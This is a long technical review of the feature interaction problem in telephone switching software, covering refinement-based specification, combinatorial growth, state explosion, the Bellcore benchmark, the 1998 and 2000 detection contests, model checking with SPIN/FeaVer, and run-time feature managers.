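Adding call waiting makes g false, because some callers now hear ringing. Call forwarding when busy also makes g false. Neither feature has a bug, since customers pay for them to change what happens on a busy line. An addition that makes a true statement false is called a non-monotonic extension. Calder and colleagues observe that adding features nearly always requires some change to the original service.

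Anything that relied on g is also affected. Automatic callback, for instance, depended on a busy line being unable to take another call, and call waiting changed that. The designers of a feature may not even know that they are relying on such a fact. Calder and colleagues quote two researchers, Hoover and Rochefort, who regarded initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions. A feature can pass every test because of a fact that happens to be true of the current system, then stop working when a later feature changes that fact.

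An engineer who adds a feature has to check its own property and recheck the properties of all the earlier features, along with earlier decisions about how those features should interact. For example, call waiting and call forwarding might work together because of a rule that forwarding acts only when another caller is already waiting. A third feature that changes what counts as waiting could make the two conflict without modifying either one.

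According to Calder and colleagues, Velthuijsen was the first to describe this difficulty, and he suggested using non-monotonic logics, in which a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Most researchers kept to ordinary logics and added special techniques. Hall, for example, separated a feature's foreground behaviour from its background behaviour. Roughly, the foreground is what the feature is meant to do, and the background is the surrounding telephone service that its description must include to make sense. A description of forwarding when busy may mention, as background, that the telephone rings if the line is free. If do-not-disturb later stops the ringing, a naive comparison would show a conflict with forwarding. Separating the two let Hall dismiss many spurious interactions of this general type.

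Klein, Prehofer and Rumpe (1997), in *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams*, try to keep additions monotonic by promising less at the start. They treat a specification as the set of all behaviours that it permits. A system S' refines a system S if

behaviours(S') ⊆ behaviours(S)

or in words, if everything that S' can do was already permitted by S. Any guarantee that held for all the behaviours of S then also holds for S', so the old proofs remain valid. A feature, on this view, is a refinement that settles something the earlier specification left open. The basic call would not promise a busy tone. It would say nothing about what happens when the line is busy, and call waiting or call forwarding could fill the gap.

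Two features can be defined as conflicting if each can refine the system independently but no further refinement includes both. Call waiting and call-forwarding-on-busy conflict because each specifies how to handle a call to a busy line, which the basic system leaves open, and no system can handle the same call both ways at once.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the method has drawbacks. The first specification has to be general enough to leave room for features that nobody has invented yet, and if it isn't, designers may have to return to an earlier stage. To combine features that conflict, they have to revise one of the specifications instead of refining it. Some behaviour is then no longer guaranteed, and everything that relied on it has to change too. The definition also applies only to features that can be added independently. If one feature builds on another, its developer has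 to know about the other and resolve any conflict by hand, as telephone engineers had always done.

### Too little detail and too much

This reasoning relies on descriptions, which can be too abstract or too detailed. Calder (1998), in *What Use are Formal Design and Analysis Methods to Telecommunications Services*, lists the difficulty of finding a suitable level of abstraction as a weakness of formal analysis, and adds that a bad choice can make the whole analysis useless.

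A description with too little detail usually omits what a feature leaves unchanged. Logicians call this the frame problem. The description of Ben's forwarding might include the change of destination from Ben to Carla, but not whether Ana remains the caller. On some systems she does not, because forwarding replaces her number with Ben's. The switch has then set up one call from Ana to Ben and another from Ben to Carla, but technically none from Ana to Carla. An analyst who wrote p1 in terms of the caller's number would find that both properties hold, even though Ana and Carla are talking to each other.

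The same gap can cause opposite mistakes, depending on what the checking program looks for. If the program looks for one possible situation in which all the formulas are true, it may fill the gap in whatever way makes them true and miss an interaction. If it looks for any run that breaks a property, it may fill the gap in a way the real switch never would and report an interaction that cannot happen.

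The wording of a property matters as much as the detail in the model. Calder and Miller's forwarding property requires the switch to attempt a call to the new destination. If p2 likewise required only an attempt, and p1 prohibited only a completed connection, a switch could satisfy both by trying to forward Ana's call and letting the screening feature block it. The properties would no longer conflict, but Ben would still lose the call.

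Too much detail tends to create false alarms, since a program may report a clash between two features that exists only because of how someone modelled them. Calder gives an example from elsewhere in software of a specification that demanded more than intended. Researchers specified a stack, which is a store from which one removes the most recently added item first, with an equation saying that adding an item and then removing it gives back the original stack. The usual way of programming a stack does not satisfy this equation. It keeps the items in a row of memory cells and records the position of the top one. Removing an item changes the recorded position but leaves the old value in its cell, so the stored data are not strictly the same as before. No user of the stack would notice the difference, and the researchers hadn't meant to forbid it.

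Any model also differs from the working switch. Calder notes that a service may behave very differently from its specification, especially where the code is old and undocumented. A proof about the model is useful to an operator only if the model resembles the system in the relevant respects, which the proof can't establish.

### How many combinations there are

The first contest for detection tools, which accompanied the fifth feature interaction workshop, used 12 features, as du Bousquet, in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*, records. Twelve features make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 groups of three. For larger numbers:

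| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| 24 | 276 | 2,024 | 16,777,216 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

As the number of features grows, the number of pairs grows quadratically and the number of groups of three grows cubically. Only the total number of subsets, 2^n for n features, grows exponentially. Doubling the features from 12 to 24 therefore multiplies the pairs by about four, the groups of three by about nine, and the subsets by 4,096. Researchers sometimes confuse these growth rates. Calder and colleagues, for example, write that information about pairs of services grows exponentially with the number of services, when it grows quadratically.

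If an engineer needed an hour to check each pair, 100 features would take 4,950 hours, or about three years of full-time work, which is expensive but possible for a telephone company. Checking every group of three would take one person about 95 years. A large team might manage that if it had a good reason, but nobody will ever check every subset. An auditor who hears that checking every pair is impossible because of exponential growth should therefore ask which of these numbers the speaker means.

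More checks are needed when the order of the features affects the result, as it does in a stack of layers. Each pair then needs two checks and each group of three needs six, so 12 features require 132 checks for pairs and 1,320 for groups of three. Rules that forbid many of the combinations reduce the number. *Causality in Configurable Software Systems* (Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues, 2022) describes a small email program with six features, counting the basic mail function. Six features have 64 subsets, but only eight are valid configurations, because the mail function is compulsory and a user who wants encryption must choose exactly one of three methods.

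Testing every pair of features can miss an interaction, because an interaction may require three or more features. Suppose a switch can reserve two special circuits for each call, and three features each need one. Any two of the features work together, but all three do not, which makes this an irreducible three-way interaction. Later studies of other software have tried to measure how often such cases occur. Calder reported in 1998 that most formal analyses could only consider features in pairs.

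It can also be hard to tell whether a failure needs all the features that were present when it happened. Dubslaff and colleagues define a cause by what would have happened otherwise. A selection of features causes an effect if every valid configuration with that selection shows the effect, and if dropping any single condition from the selection would allow a configuration that doesn't show it. For the switch with two circuits, the selection has to include all three features. If a failure appears with three features but persists when one of them is removed, it was a pairwise interaction that didn't need the third feature.

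These counts measure how many combinations there are to check, not how many are faulty. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, but they could have three harmful interactions or three thousand. Griffeth's count of specified interactions doesn't give the number of harmful ones either, because it included intended interactions.

### One combination can be too large by itself

An analyst may be unable to examine every possible behavior of even a single pair of features. A state of the model records what every telephone and connection is doing at one moment. If each telephone can be in any of k states, n telephones can together be in as many as k^n states. This exponential growth, known as state explosion, comes on top of the growth in the number of feature combinations.

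Calder and Miller checked the property for unconditional forwarding, with only that feature present, on models with three and four users. The three-user model had about 7,000 states and took 2.8 seconds to check. The four-user model had about 420,000 states and took 80 seconds. The extra telephone had no features of its own, but it multiplied the number of states by 60. Two features can involve as many as five people, for instance when Ben forwards to Carla and Dev forwards to someone else. If a fifth telephone multiplied the states by 60 again, there would be about 25 million.

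A real network has millions of telephones, and a proof for four of them doesn't automatically apply to five. Miller and Calder point out that the general question of whether a property holds however many components there are is undecidable, which means no procedure can answer it correctly for every system, though it can be answered for some. In their 2002 paper, they replaced all the uninvolved telephones with one abstract process that could send the others anything a real telephone might. The resulting model had about 80,000 states, fewer than the model with four users, and they proved that a property that holds in this model also holds with any number of additional plain telephones.

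They later extended the result to additional telephones with features, provided that the features are "safe", which depends on their form. Roughly, it must always be clear whether a feature is triggered by the subscription of the person whose telephone is acting, the other party, or a third party. Call screening and call forwarding meet this condition. A feature called return when free does not, because it is sometimes triggered by one party's subscription and sometimes by the other's. So a local result does extend to a larger system under conditions that an analyst can check. These conditions only cover how the additional telephones can affect a result that has already been proved, so the features under examination still have to be analysed together.

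In *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties* (2006), Calder and Miller report that the number of cases grew rapidly, as did the number of states, because they had to check each property for different features and different arrangements of users. They reduced the models, used symmetry to avoid repeating equivalent checks, and wrote scripts to run the remaining checks. They say their analysis was more extensive than others in the field.

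Such effort may not find anything that experienced engineers don't already know. In 1998 Calder saw little evidence that formal analysis had uncovered previously unknown interactions. The two that Bredereke found are a modest exception, and they came from his own specification, which he could search for as long as he liked.

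## Controlled trials of design-time detection tools

A researcher who describes a few features of their own choosing and searches the description will probably find an interaction, since people tend to choose features they already know interact. Calder and colleagues complain that most case studies covered only a few experiments on known cases. A fairer trial uses features that somebody else chose and compares the results with somebody else's list of interactions. The Bellcore benchmark made one such trial possible, and the organisers of the feature interaction workshops ran two more as contests in 1998 and 2000.

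### From a table to a verdict

A design-time tool combines descriptions of features with the basic call, searches the combination and reports anything that breaks a rule. The method of Braithwaite and Atlee is easy to follow through these steps. The analyst writes each feature as a table, and every row of the table describes one possible step:

(state, input) → (new state, outputs, assertions)

An assertion is a statement that a feature adds to a list and that stays there until the feature withdraws it. For example, call waiting's first row for an incoming call applies when the basic call has found no free line and is about to send the busy tone. Call waiting prevents the busy tone, looks for a way to accept a second call, and asserts that it is using the line's bridge, a circuit that lets a subscriber have two calls at once.

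The next step is to stack the features on the basic call in every possible order. If a subscriber can use both features on outgoing and incoming calls, there are four arrangements, because either feature can be on top in either kind of call. If two people on the same call can have one feature each, there are two more. A feature that starts a new call, such as three-way calling, adds more.

The program then traces each arrangement from the moment the caller's basic call leaves its idle state. When more than one thing could happen next, it follows one path to the end, then goes back and follows the others. It goes through each loop only once, because Braithwaite and Atlee had not come across a feature whose behaviour depends on how many times a loop repeats.

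The program makes four checks at every state. It reports a control interaction when two of a subscriber's features are waiting for the same signal, such as the flash used by both call waiting and three-way calling. It reports a contention when a subscriber's features request more of a resource than the switch can supply, such as two bridges on a line that has one.

For the third check, the program marks any item of information that a feature changes. If Ana blocks the display of her number, the blocking feature sends out her call request with the number marked, and the program reports an interaction as soon as the marked number reaches the display feature at the other end. The last check compares the assertions on the list. Call screening can require that whenever the list shows Ana connected to someone, it also shows that screening has checked that person's number. The requirement fails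 if forwarding connects her to Carla, whose number screening never checked.

An interaction that a tool reports is not necessarily harmful, and Braithwaite and Atlee also wanted a tool to confirm intended interactions such as number blocking. A tool can also report an interaction that no subscriber will ever encounter. Braithwaite and Atlee's example of the ambiguous flash requires call waiting and three-way calling to be active together on one line, but they concede in a footnote that competition for the bridge would prevent this.

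### The score against the Bellcore benchmark

In 1994 the method was a notation and a set of algorithms. Atlee's group then built prototype programs, and in 1997 Au and Atlee scored them against the benchmark. The programs detected 11 of the 23 interactions. Au and Atlee expected four more once they had finished the part that checks assertions. Their results, sorted by the benchmark's categories, are:

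| What the interaction involves | Interactions | Detected | Expected later | Not detectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, one component | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One user, several components | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Several users, one component | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Several users, several components | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| A customer's feature and a system function | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 11 | 4 | 8 |

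Six of the 11 were control interactions. Three belonged to a class the group had added since 1994, in which combining features makes some normal state of a call unreachable. For example, if two people forward their calls to each other, no call to either of them ever arrives. The other two were contention for the bridge and the altered number in number blocking. The four interactions that had to wait included the clash between call screening and call forwarding.

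Seven of the eight failures came from the notation. Au and Atlee had designed it for features that a switch provides to its customers, so it did not cover hotel billing and similar functions. The "#" clash between credit-card calling and voice mail failed because a feature in this notation can move the basic call only along steps that the basic call already has. Credit-card calling has to take the customer from an active conversation back to dialling, and the basic call has no such step.

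The last failure involved two features that keep calling each other's busy line. Au and Atlee could describe both features, but the notation had no durations, so the search could not find a fault that depends on two things happening at once. Leaving out durations also let the search follow impossible calls, in which other features complete a long series of steps before a short timeout expires.

The programs found everything in the top row and nothing in the bottom row, so their score of 11 out of 23 is a poor guide to how they would do on a different mixture of features. The trial also wasn't blind, because Au and Atlee knew which interactions to look for. They based their descriptions on a switch manufacturer's manual and their own university's telephones. A success shows that the notation can express the interaction and that the search then finds it, but an engineer who didn't know the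 answer might have described the feature differently and missed it. The benchmark also lists only pairs that do interact, so it can't be used to count false alarms.

The searches were small enough to finish, but the largest was for the arrangement with the least to find. A group of calls had about 200 transitions with three-way calling alone and about 1,000 with call waiting alone. With three-way calling on one person's line and call waiting on another's, it had more than 5,000. The two features hardly affect each other in this arrangement, so their steps can occur in almost any order, and the program has to follow each order separately.

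### The contest of 1998

Griffeth and three fellow organisers write in *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000) that they wanted the contest to encourage people to test and compare different approaches. Contestants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features, working from the features' requirements. According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), the organisers published ten features on 15 February 1998, with results due by 15 July, and then released two more, with results due by 1 August. (The abstract misprints the year of this second phase as 1988.) Six contestants entered.

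*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999), by the contest's winner, describes the rules in more detail. All contestants worked from the same model of a small network, with telephones, a switch, a service control point and a billing system. A user could lift the receiver, hang up, dial or flash. Each feature came with a short English description and a diagram in a notation called Chisel. A Chisel diagram consists of numbered points joined by lines. Each point carries one or more events, such as "B's telephone starts ringing", and each route through the diagram is one way a call can go.

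Since all six contestants began with the same diagrams, differences between their results had to come from the tools or the people using them. Few operators have such diagrams. Calder and colleagues call working telephone systems "notoriously poorly documented", and a real network would change during five months of analysis. The second phase imitated change to some extent by adding two features, but these also came with complete diagrams.

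The contest committee compared the entries with a list of interactions it believed existed among the 12 features. This was a reasonable way to score a contest, but it can't show how complete any tool is, because an interaction that the committee and all six contestants overlooked would not have lowered any score.

### Lutess

The winning tool, Lutess, tests a simulated network with random input. Du Bousquet's team in Grenoble first translated each diagram into state machines, one for each person's role in the call. The basic call needed two machines, and call forwarding needed three. The team wrote them in Lustre, a language for "synchronous" programs, which read all their inputs and produce all their outputs at each tick of a common clock. All the parts react in the same tick, so the tester does not have to consider the orders in which they might act. Each simulation had four telephones,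 each with up to two features.

A test needs two further descriptions. One contains constraints on what users can do, for instance that nobody can lift a receiver twice without hanging up in between. The other, the oracle, contains the properties that the features should have. A test then goes as follows:

1. Lutess picks an action at random from those that the constraints allow.
2. The simulated network responds.
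3. The oracle checks the action and the response against the properties, and Lutess records any violation.
4. Lutess picks the next action, taking the response into account.

Purely random users behave oddly. With four telephones, they call their own number one time in four. The team could therefore guide the users' choices by setting probabilities, describing typical sequences of actions, or favouring actions likely to break a property. They ran about a million test cases on each of 78 configurations, which covered every pair of 12 features, including each feature paired with a copy of itself.

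The team also tried two rules for combining features. Under the first, a feature with priority hides whatever the other does. Under the second, both features' messages go out, and two different messages to the same telephone produce an undefined message, which counts as an interaction. Suppose Ana has call forwarding and number display, and forwards her calls to Ben, who also has number display. In the contest's description, number display acts when somebody dials the subscriber's number, so the caller's number wrongly appears on Ana's telephone, which isn't ringing, and fails to appear on Ben's. If forwarding has priority, it hides the fault on Ana's telephone. The rule without priority revealed both faults, and du Bousquet found it better for detection.

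The Lutess team reported 83 interactions. Du Bousquet writes that three quarters of them were valid, 14 were invalid, and the team missed 19. These figures do not quite agree, because 14 invalid reports would leave 69 valid ones, or 83 per cent of the total. On either count, the team found a little over three quarters of the interactions on the committee's list, assuming the list consisted of the valid reports and the misses.

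Du Bousquet attributes most of the invalid reports to the team's reading of the English descriptions. One feature, Teen Line, blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team concluded that the subscriber should not have to pay for any call during those hours without the code. Lutess reported a violation when the same line also forwarded calls, because the subscriber pays for the forwarded part. The committee rejected the report because it did not consider the property a requirement of Teen Line, although a parent paying the bill might expect it.

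The misses also came from gaps in the properties. With most features, hanging up ends the call, and the English descriptions left this unstated. Call waiting is an exception, because a subscriber who hangs up may still have someone on hold. The team never wrote a property about how a call ends, so the oracle had nothing to check when two features conflicted over it. A faster tool with the same properties would have missed the same interactions, so the score measures the team's skill in writing requirements as much as the performance of Lutess.

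### Testing or exhaustive search

Random tests cannot rule out an interaction, and du Bousquet admits that deciding when to stop testing was one of the team's main problems. The team added counters to see how often each feature was used, because a test in which nobody triggers call forwarding reveals nothing about it.

They also applied a model checker, Lesar, to 12 of the pairs, starting with the simplest features. Lesar could build a searchable model for eight pairs and ran out of time or memory on the other four. Lutess had found 12 interactions among the 12 pairs. Lesar found six of them and missed the six in the four pairs that were too large. For the simplest pairs, however, Lesar proved the properties for every arrangement of subscribers at once, while Lutess needed someone to choose who subscribed to which features.

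A proof from Lesar could still be wrong about the network. In one case the team restricted the users' behaviour too much, and Lesar proved a property that was false under the correct restrictions. Running the model and observing its behaviour would have exposed the mistake. Du Bousquet recommends combining the methods but concludes that testing suits feature interaction better. The evidence for this conclusion comes from 12 pairs on a workstation with 128 megabytes of memory. Later model checking by Calder and Miller suggests that the better method depends on how well the analyst reduces the model.

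### The other published methods

The journal *Computer Networks* published the best contest papers in April 2000. Researchr's listing for the journal includes three methods besides Lutess: one based on the language LOTOS, Hall's foreground and background models, and a hybrid model by Siddiqi and Atlee. Du Bousquet gives no scores for the other contestants, so readers cannot tell how far ahead Lutess, the winner, was or whether the others missed the same interactions.

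LOTOS describes a system as processes that run in parallel and synchronise on shared events. Au and Atlee summarise an early LOTOS-based method in which the analyst writes the features as processes and adds another process that expresses what a feature is meant to achieve. The tools then search for a run in which the feature fails to achieve it. There were too many states to explore, so the analyst had to supply a search strategy and inspect the resulting runs by hand. Lutess instead used random input and an automatic verdict. The LOTOS method can reach a rare situation sooner if the analyst suspects it, but it relies more on the analyst to know where to look.

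*A Hybrid Model for Specifying Features and Detecting Interactions* (Siddiqi and Atlee, 2000) keeps the layered stacks of the earlier Waterloo work. A feature has to request a transition before making it, so the features above it can intervene.

Hall's separation of a feature's own purpose (foreground) from the surrounding telephone service is useful because each feature's Chisel diagram includes much of the basic call. Call waiting, for example, replaces the busy tone with ringing. If the diagrams for number display, Teen Line and several other features all show a busy tone when the line is busy, a program that compares whole diagrams will report a disagreement between call waiting and each of them, even though the busy tone comes from the basic call and has no part in those features' own purposes.

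Under Hall's distinction, these spurious reports are clashes between the foreground of one feature and the background of another, and the analyst can set them aside. Call waiting and call forwarding when busy still produce a report, because both are meant to change what happens on a busy line. Calder and colleagues consider the distinction a notable contribution, partly because it explains why the spurious reports arise.

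Analysts must draw the distinction carefully, though. Automatic callback starts from a busy tone, which call waiting removes. If an analyst treated that tone as background in automatic callback, a simple version of the rule would exclude an interaction that is in the Bellcore benchmark. Hall's method might still detect it, since Calder and colleagues list him among those who check stated properties as well as behaviour, but someone would first have to state that automatic callback needs the busy tone.

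### The contest of 2000

Kolberg, Magill, Marples and Reiff-Marganiec organised a second contest for the sixth workshop, FIW'00, and excluded tools that any of them had developed. Contestants had from 23 August 1999 to 28 January 2000 to analyse ten features, and then two weeks for two more. The organisers announced that they would judge each tool by how many of the features its language could describe and how many valid interactions it found. Neither criterion penalised invalid reports, so a tool could do well while reporting too much, which would be a serious defect for an engineer who has to read the reports.

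In the second phase, FIW'00 contestants had to add call transfer and group ringing. Call transfer lets a subscriber put one person on hold, call another and hang up, which connects the other two. This gave another meaning to hanging up, which had already caused Lutess to miss interactions in 1998. Group ringing makes an incoming call ring at three telephones and connects the first to answer. It needs four telephones, including the caller's, so a simulation of the size that du Bousquet's team had used would have no telephone left to receive a forwarded call.

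The organisers also encouraged contestants to look for interactions among three features. A tool that had barely finished checking the pairs in time would have had little chance of checking every group of three.

The FIW'00 organisers hoped that the contest would produce a catalogue of interactions, which suggests that they did not consider their own list complete. They also published corrections to the features during the contest, so the specification writers had made mistakes or left things unclear even though they knew that rival teams would go through their work line by line. In 1998 Lutess had exposed similar faults, such as missing transitions and messages that the network never sent, before the search for interactions began.

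*Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) records "several submissions". Calder and colleagues mention in their review that contestants in the two contests found unexpected interactions. Three of these four researchers had served on the second contest's committee, so they were well placed to know, but also likely to view it favourably. Even so, Calder and colleagues conclude that research had not concentrated on finding new interactions.

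Researchers can also use a published contest to develop their methods. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a paper from the 2000 workshop in which Khoumsi and Bevelo present a method they developed after a thorough study of the 1998 contest. Studying earlier failures is a sensible way to improve a method, but success on the 1998 features would then be weak evidence that the method works on others.

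### Filtering and the analyst's part

The contests had only 12 features, so contestants could examine every pair. An operator with hundreds of features cannot, so many researchers proposed a filter, a quick first pass that discards combinations unlikely to interact. Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, reduce each feature to its preconditions, triggers, results and constraints. A program looks for contradictions among these descriptions, and only the suspected pairs go on to testing in LOTOS.

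The filter would keep call waiting and call forwarding when busy, for example, because their triggers and preconditions match but their results are incompatible. It could discard abbreviated dialling and number display, which act on different events and have no conflicting results. If a filter removes 90% of the 4,950 pairs among 100 features, 495 remain. At an hour per pair, those would take one person about three months, instead of three years for all 4,950.

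A filter that keeps a harmless pair wastes an hour, but one that discards a harmful pair lets it go into service without further examination. A filter that looked only for shared triggers would discard the pair of call screening and call forwarding, because they act at different stages of a call. To keep that pair, the filter has to compare the constraint "Ana is never connected to Carla" with the result of forwarding. Anyone who relies on a filter should therefore also examine a sample of the discarded pairs, since the detection stage checks only the ones that passed.

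Calder and colleagues found that filtering had become the preferred framework, even though the techniques varied widely. They cite one industrial-scale study, by Kimbler and colleagues, that filtered features using tables of interactions. The European research project P509 developed a complete process with three stages, filtering, then detection, then solution, but companies would have had to change how they did business to adopt it.

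Calder and colleagues interpret the popularity of filtering as a sign that many researchers accept that automation is suitable only for "directing a comprehensive manual analysis". Some tool builders said the same. Ouabdesselam, one of the developers of Lutess, wrote with Bernot and Klay in slides from 1999 that nobody had a satisfactory complete model of bad interactions and that every new set of features needed human help. They advised testing the features anyway, since testing can proceed step by step while experts correct the model.

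The Lutess results support this view. Once the team had supplied the properties, the tool could run a million tests on each configuration without supervision. The false alarms about Teen Line and the missed interactions involving hanging up both arose earlier, when people decided what a short English paragraph required of a feature.

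## Verification, run-time control and architecture in working telephone systems

The contestants analysed descriptions written by the organisers. A working switch contains far more code, much of it old and badly documented, and its callers won't wait while a program searches for clashes between features. Engineers working on these systems checked the code itself, added software that resolved clashes during the call, or changed how features fitted together.

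### Checking the code of a commercial switch

Calder and colleagues complained that most case studies were small. The one exception they named was Holzmann and Smith's use of the model checker SPIN on parts of the PathStar access server, a Lucent product that handled telephone calls. According to *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000), they built a tool called FeaVer and used it to check a significant part of PathStar's call-processing software.

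Holzmann, in *Software Model Checking*, a set of lecture notes from Bell Labs, explains how such a check works. Suppose the engineers require that a caller who reaches a busy line must eventually either hear the busy tone or hang up. They would proceed as follows:

1. They write the requirement in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". If b means that the caller has reached a busy line, t that the caller hears the busy tone, and h that the caller hangs up, the requirement is: always (b implies eventually (t or h)).
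2. They negate it, which gives: eventually (b and always not (t or h)). A program turns this formula into an automaton, a state machine that accepts only the runs that break the requirement.
3. They derive a second automaton from the switch's software, leaving out whatever has no bearing on the requirement.
4. SPIN searches for a run that both automata allow. The modelled software can perform such a run, and the requirement forbids it.
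5. If SPIN finds one, the tool translates it back into steps of the original program, so that an engineer can follow it in the code.

If the line has call waiting, SPIN would find such a run, because the caller hears ringing instead of the busy tone and might let it ring for ever. The engineers would then have to decide whether to change the software or the requirement.

Deriving the model from the source code narrows the gap between a proof and the working switch. Holzmann notes that the opposite approach, verifying a model first and then refining it into a program, has long had advocates but has received little attention in industry. The abstraction can still be misleading, as can wrong assumptions about how people use the system. For instance, SPIN could not find the benchmark's clash between call waiting and three-way calling if the engineers assumed that nobody flashes before the call-waiting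 tone sounds.

FeaVer kept the requirements in a database with the latest result for each. An engineer could start new checks from a web browser and typically had error reports within minutes, either as a chart of messages or as a trace through the source code. After trying a fix, the engineer could run the checks again. The Bell Labs summary describes early detection of feature interactions as a main strength of FeaVer. But it gives no count of the requirements or errors, so it doesn't show how many errors FeaVer caught that ordinary testing would have missed.

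Such checks had become practical only recently. In 1980 Holzmann's group used an early tool on a model of an experimental Bell Labs switch and found a number of design problems, but no machine of the time could search the model exhaustively. Holzmann reports that by about 2000 better algorithms and faster computers had cut the time for a full check of the same model from seven days to seven seconds, a speedup of 86,400 times. In Calder and Miller's experiments, though, adding a fourth telephone made one check nearly 30 times slower. At that rate, about three more telephones would cancel the entire speedup.

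Program size was another limit. *Software Model Checking in Practice* lists earlier successes, including the analysis of a network server with FeaVer, all on programs of at most a few thousand lines. It then reports on a much larger critical program, Lucent's call-processing library for CDMA mobile networks, which ran on base stations.

In both cases Lucent's researchers were checking Lucent's own software. An operator that bought features from several companies had no source code to derive a model from, which made methods that work during the call more attractive.

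### A manager that tries the alternatives

The standard for the Intelligent Network already included a basic "feature manager", a program that observes calls and can intervene in them. According to Calder and colleagues, its only function is to prevent multiple services from being active in the same segment of a call. This avoids some clashes but also rules out combinations that would have worked.

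Other designs gave the manager more information. Homayoon and Singh proposed tables that relate features in pairs, so that the manager checks the status of one feature before allowing or refusing the other. Somebody has to write the tables, which could have up to 4,950 entries for 100 features, and a company that keeps its feature's workings secret may not help fill them in.

Marples and Magill dispensed with the tables. Their manager assumes that an interaction has occurred whenever more than one feature tries to handle the same event, and it explores the alternatives before any of them takes effect. Ana's second call, which triggers both call waiting and call forwarding when busy, would go roughly like this:

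1. A call arrives while Ana is talking, and the manager offers this event to her features.
2. Call waiting and call forwarding both respond, so the manager registers an interaction.
3. The manager lets call waiting proceed provisionally and records the messages it would send. It then rolls back, which means that it restores the situation from before the event.
4. It does the same with call forwarding.
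5. It chooses one of the recorded outcomes by a simple order of precedence and commits to it. Only now do the messages go out to the network.

A rollback can undo only what is still under the manager's control. The manager can discard an unsent instruction to ring a telephone, but it cannot undo a ring that Ana's colleague has already heard.

This method needs no source code or documentation, so it can handle a competitor's feature, or an old one that no living engineer understands, like any other. Marples and Magill tried it on DESK, a laboratory telephone system. In their review, Calder and colleagues consider DESK the feature manager closest to a real implementation, but Magill was one of the four people who wrote the review, and another, Reiff-Marganiec, was extending the method.

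Checking for features that respond to the same event misses some conflicts. Suppose Ana calls Ben, and his busy line forwards the call to Carla. Ana's screening feature has already let the call through, and only the forwarding feature responds to the busy line. The manager would detect the conflict only if it treated the forwarded call as a new event and passed it to the screening feature again. The rule can also cause false alarms. One feature may display a caller's number while another chooses a special ring for the same call, and most subscribers would be happy with both.

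Choosing among the outcomes was also difficult. Reiff-Marganiec describes the original way of resolving interactions as "essentially manual" and developed an automatic replacement. He calls every possible behaviour a "solution" and reserves "resolution" for the desirable ones. His program builds the solutions by interleaving the features' messages, then removes the solutions that break general rules. It then drops duplicates, keeps the solutions that satisfy the most features, applies priorities and picks one.

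There can be many solutions. If two features send three messages each, the messages can be interleaved in 20 ways that preserve each feature's own order. With three such features, there are 1,680 ways. Reiff-Marganiec therefore also worked out how to discard undesired behaviours while the program is still building the set of solutions.

His rules are meant to work without detailed knowledge of each feature, which makes them attractive in a market where vendors keep those details secret. But counting satisfied features ignores what each one is for. The rules could favor two minor conveniences over a screening feature that a parent had bought to protect a child, unless somebody had given screening a higher priority beforehand.

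Tsang and Magill collected information about features without asking their manufacturers. They ran each feature alone in an isolated network, recorded its pattern of messages as a "signature", and let a manager on the live network consult the stored signatures. They could record an old switch as well, as if all its software were one large feature. A signature presumably omits anything the feature didn't do during recording.

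### Features that negotiate

Griffeth and Velthuijsen represented each feature by an agent, a program with a stated goal. The agents exchanged proposals and counter-proposals until they found one that met every goal, rather than leaving the decision to an outside manager. Suppose Ana never reveals her number and Ben refuses calls from unidentified callers. These goals conflict as stated, but if Ana's underlying goal is to keep her number private and Ben's is to know who is calling, the agents could agree to display her name.

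Griffeth and Velthuijsen considered three arrangements. The agents could negotiate directly, use a negotiator that suggests solutions from past experience, or submit their scripts to an arbitrator with sole authority to decide. The researchers concentrated on the negotiator and implemented it on an experimental platform, the Touring Machine. Calder and colleagues note that no conclusive report on its success was available.

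Buhr and colleagues used a "blackboard", a shared data area where agents post information about the call. Other agents can change the entries, and so they arrive at a common goal. The Canadian manufacturer Mitel used the technique in a commercial product, MediaPath. Amer and colleagues extended the blackboard by having each agent rate how desirable an event is on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings change as the call progresses and other agents post theirs. In a conflict, the event with the highest rating goes ahead.

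Calder and colleagues treat MediaPath's use of the blackboard as the sign that the technique succeeded. A commercial product is better evidence than a simulation that the technique can run fast enough, but it doesn't show how many interactions the agents resolved or whether customers liked the results. The review's summary of ten run-time approaches lists no experimental results for this one or for four others.

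Negotiation also requires someone to know when two goals interfere. If the goal of Ana's screening agent is "refuse Carla's number when Ana dials it", the agent will accept a call that reaches Carla through Ben, but if the goal is "never connect Ana to Carla", it will reject that call. Whoever writes the goals faces the same difficulty the Lutess team had in writing properties from short English descriptions. Features on the networks of the 1990s also had hardly any way to communicate with one another, so an operator would have had to change the network's architecture to let them negotiate.

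### Why ending the call was often good enough

Many of the run-time methods simply ended the call when they found an interaction. Calder and colleagues ask whether this is a bad resolution. A single call costs very little, and losing one at most annoys the people on it. Searching for a better resolution takes processing time on a system that has to respond immediately, and the resulting behaviour may confuse the users anyway.

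The argument is sound for an ordinary call, because the caller notices the failure at once, nothing permanent has happened, and there is usually another way to reach the person. It is weaker if the same features are still active when the caller tries again, because they will probably clash again. Ana, for example, could lose the call each time she redialed Ben while his line was busy.

It also assumes that the manager finds the interaction before any damage is done. Bob's automatic email reply had already given Alice his real address, so stopping the exchange afterwards wouldn't have helped him. Ending the call also doesn't work as a default for emergency calls or the call from Thüm's baby monitor, where a lost connection is the failure the designer most needs to prevent.

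### Features as boxes in a chain

Jackson and Zave changed how features fit together. They conceived their architecture, Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), in December 1996, according to Zave's account of the project, *Distributed Feature Composition*. A team at AT&T began implementing it for internet telephony in early 1999 and had a first version running within the year.

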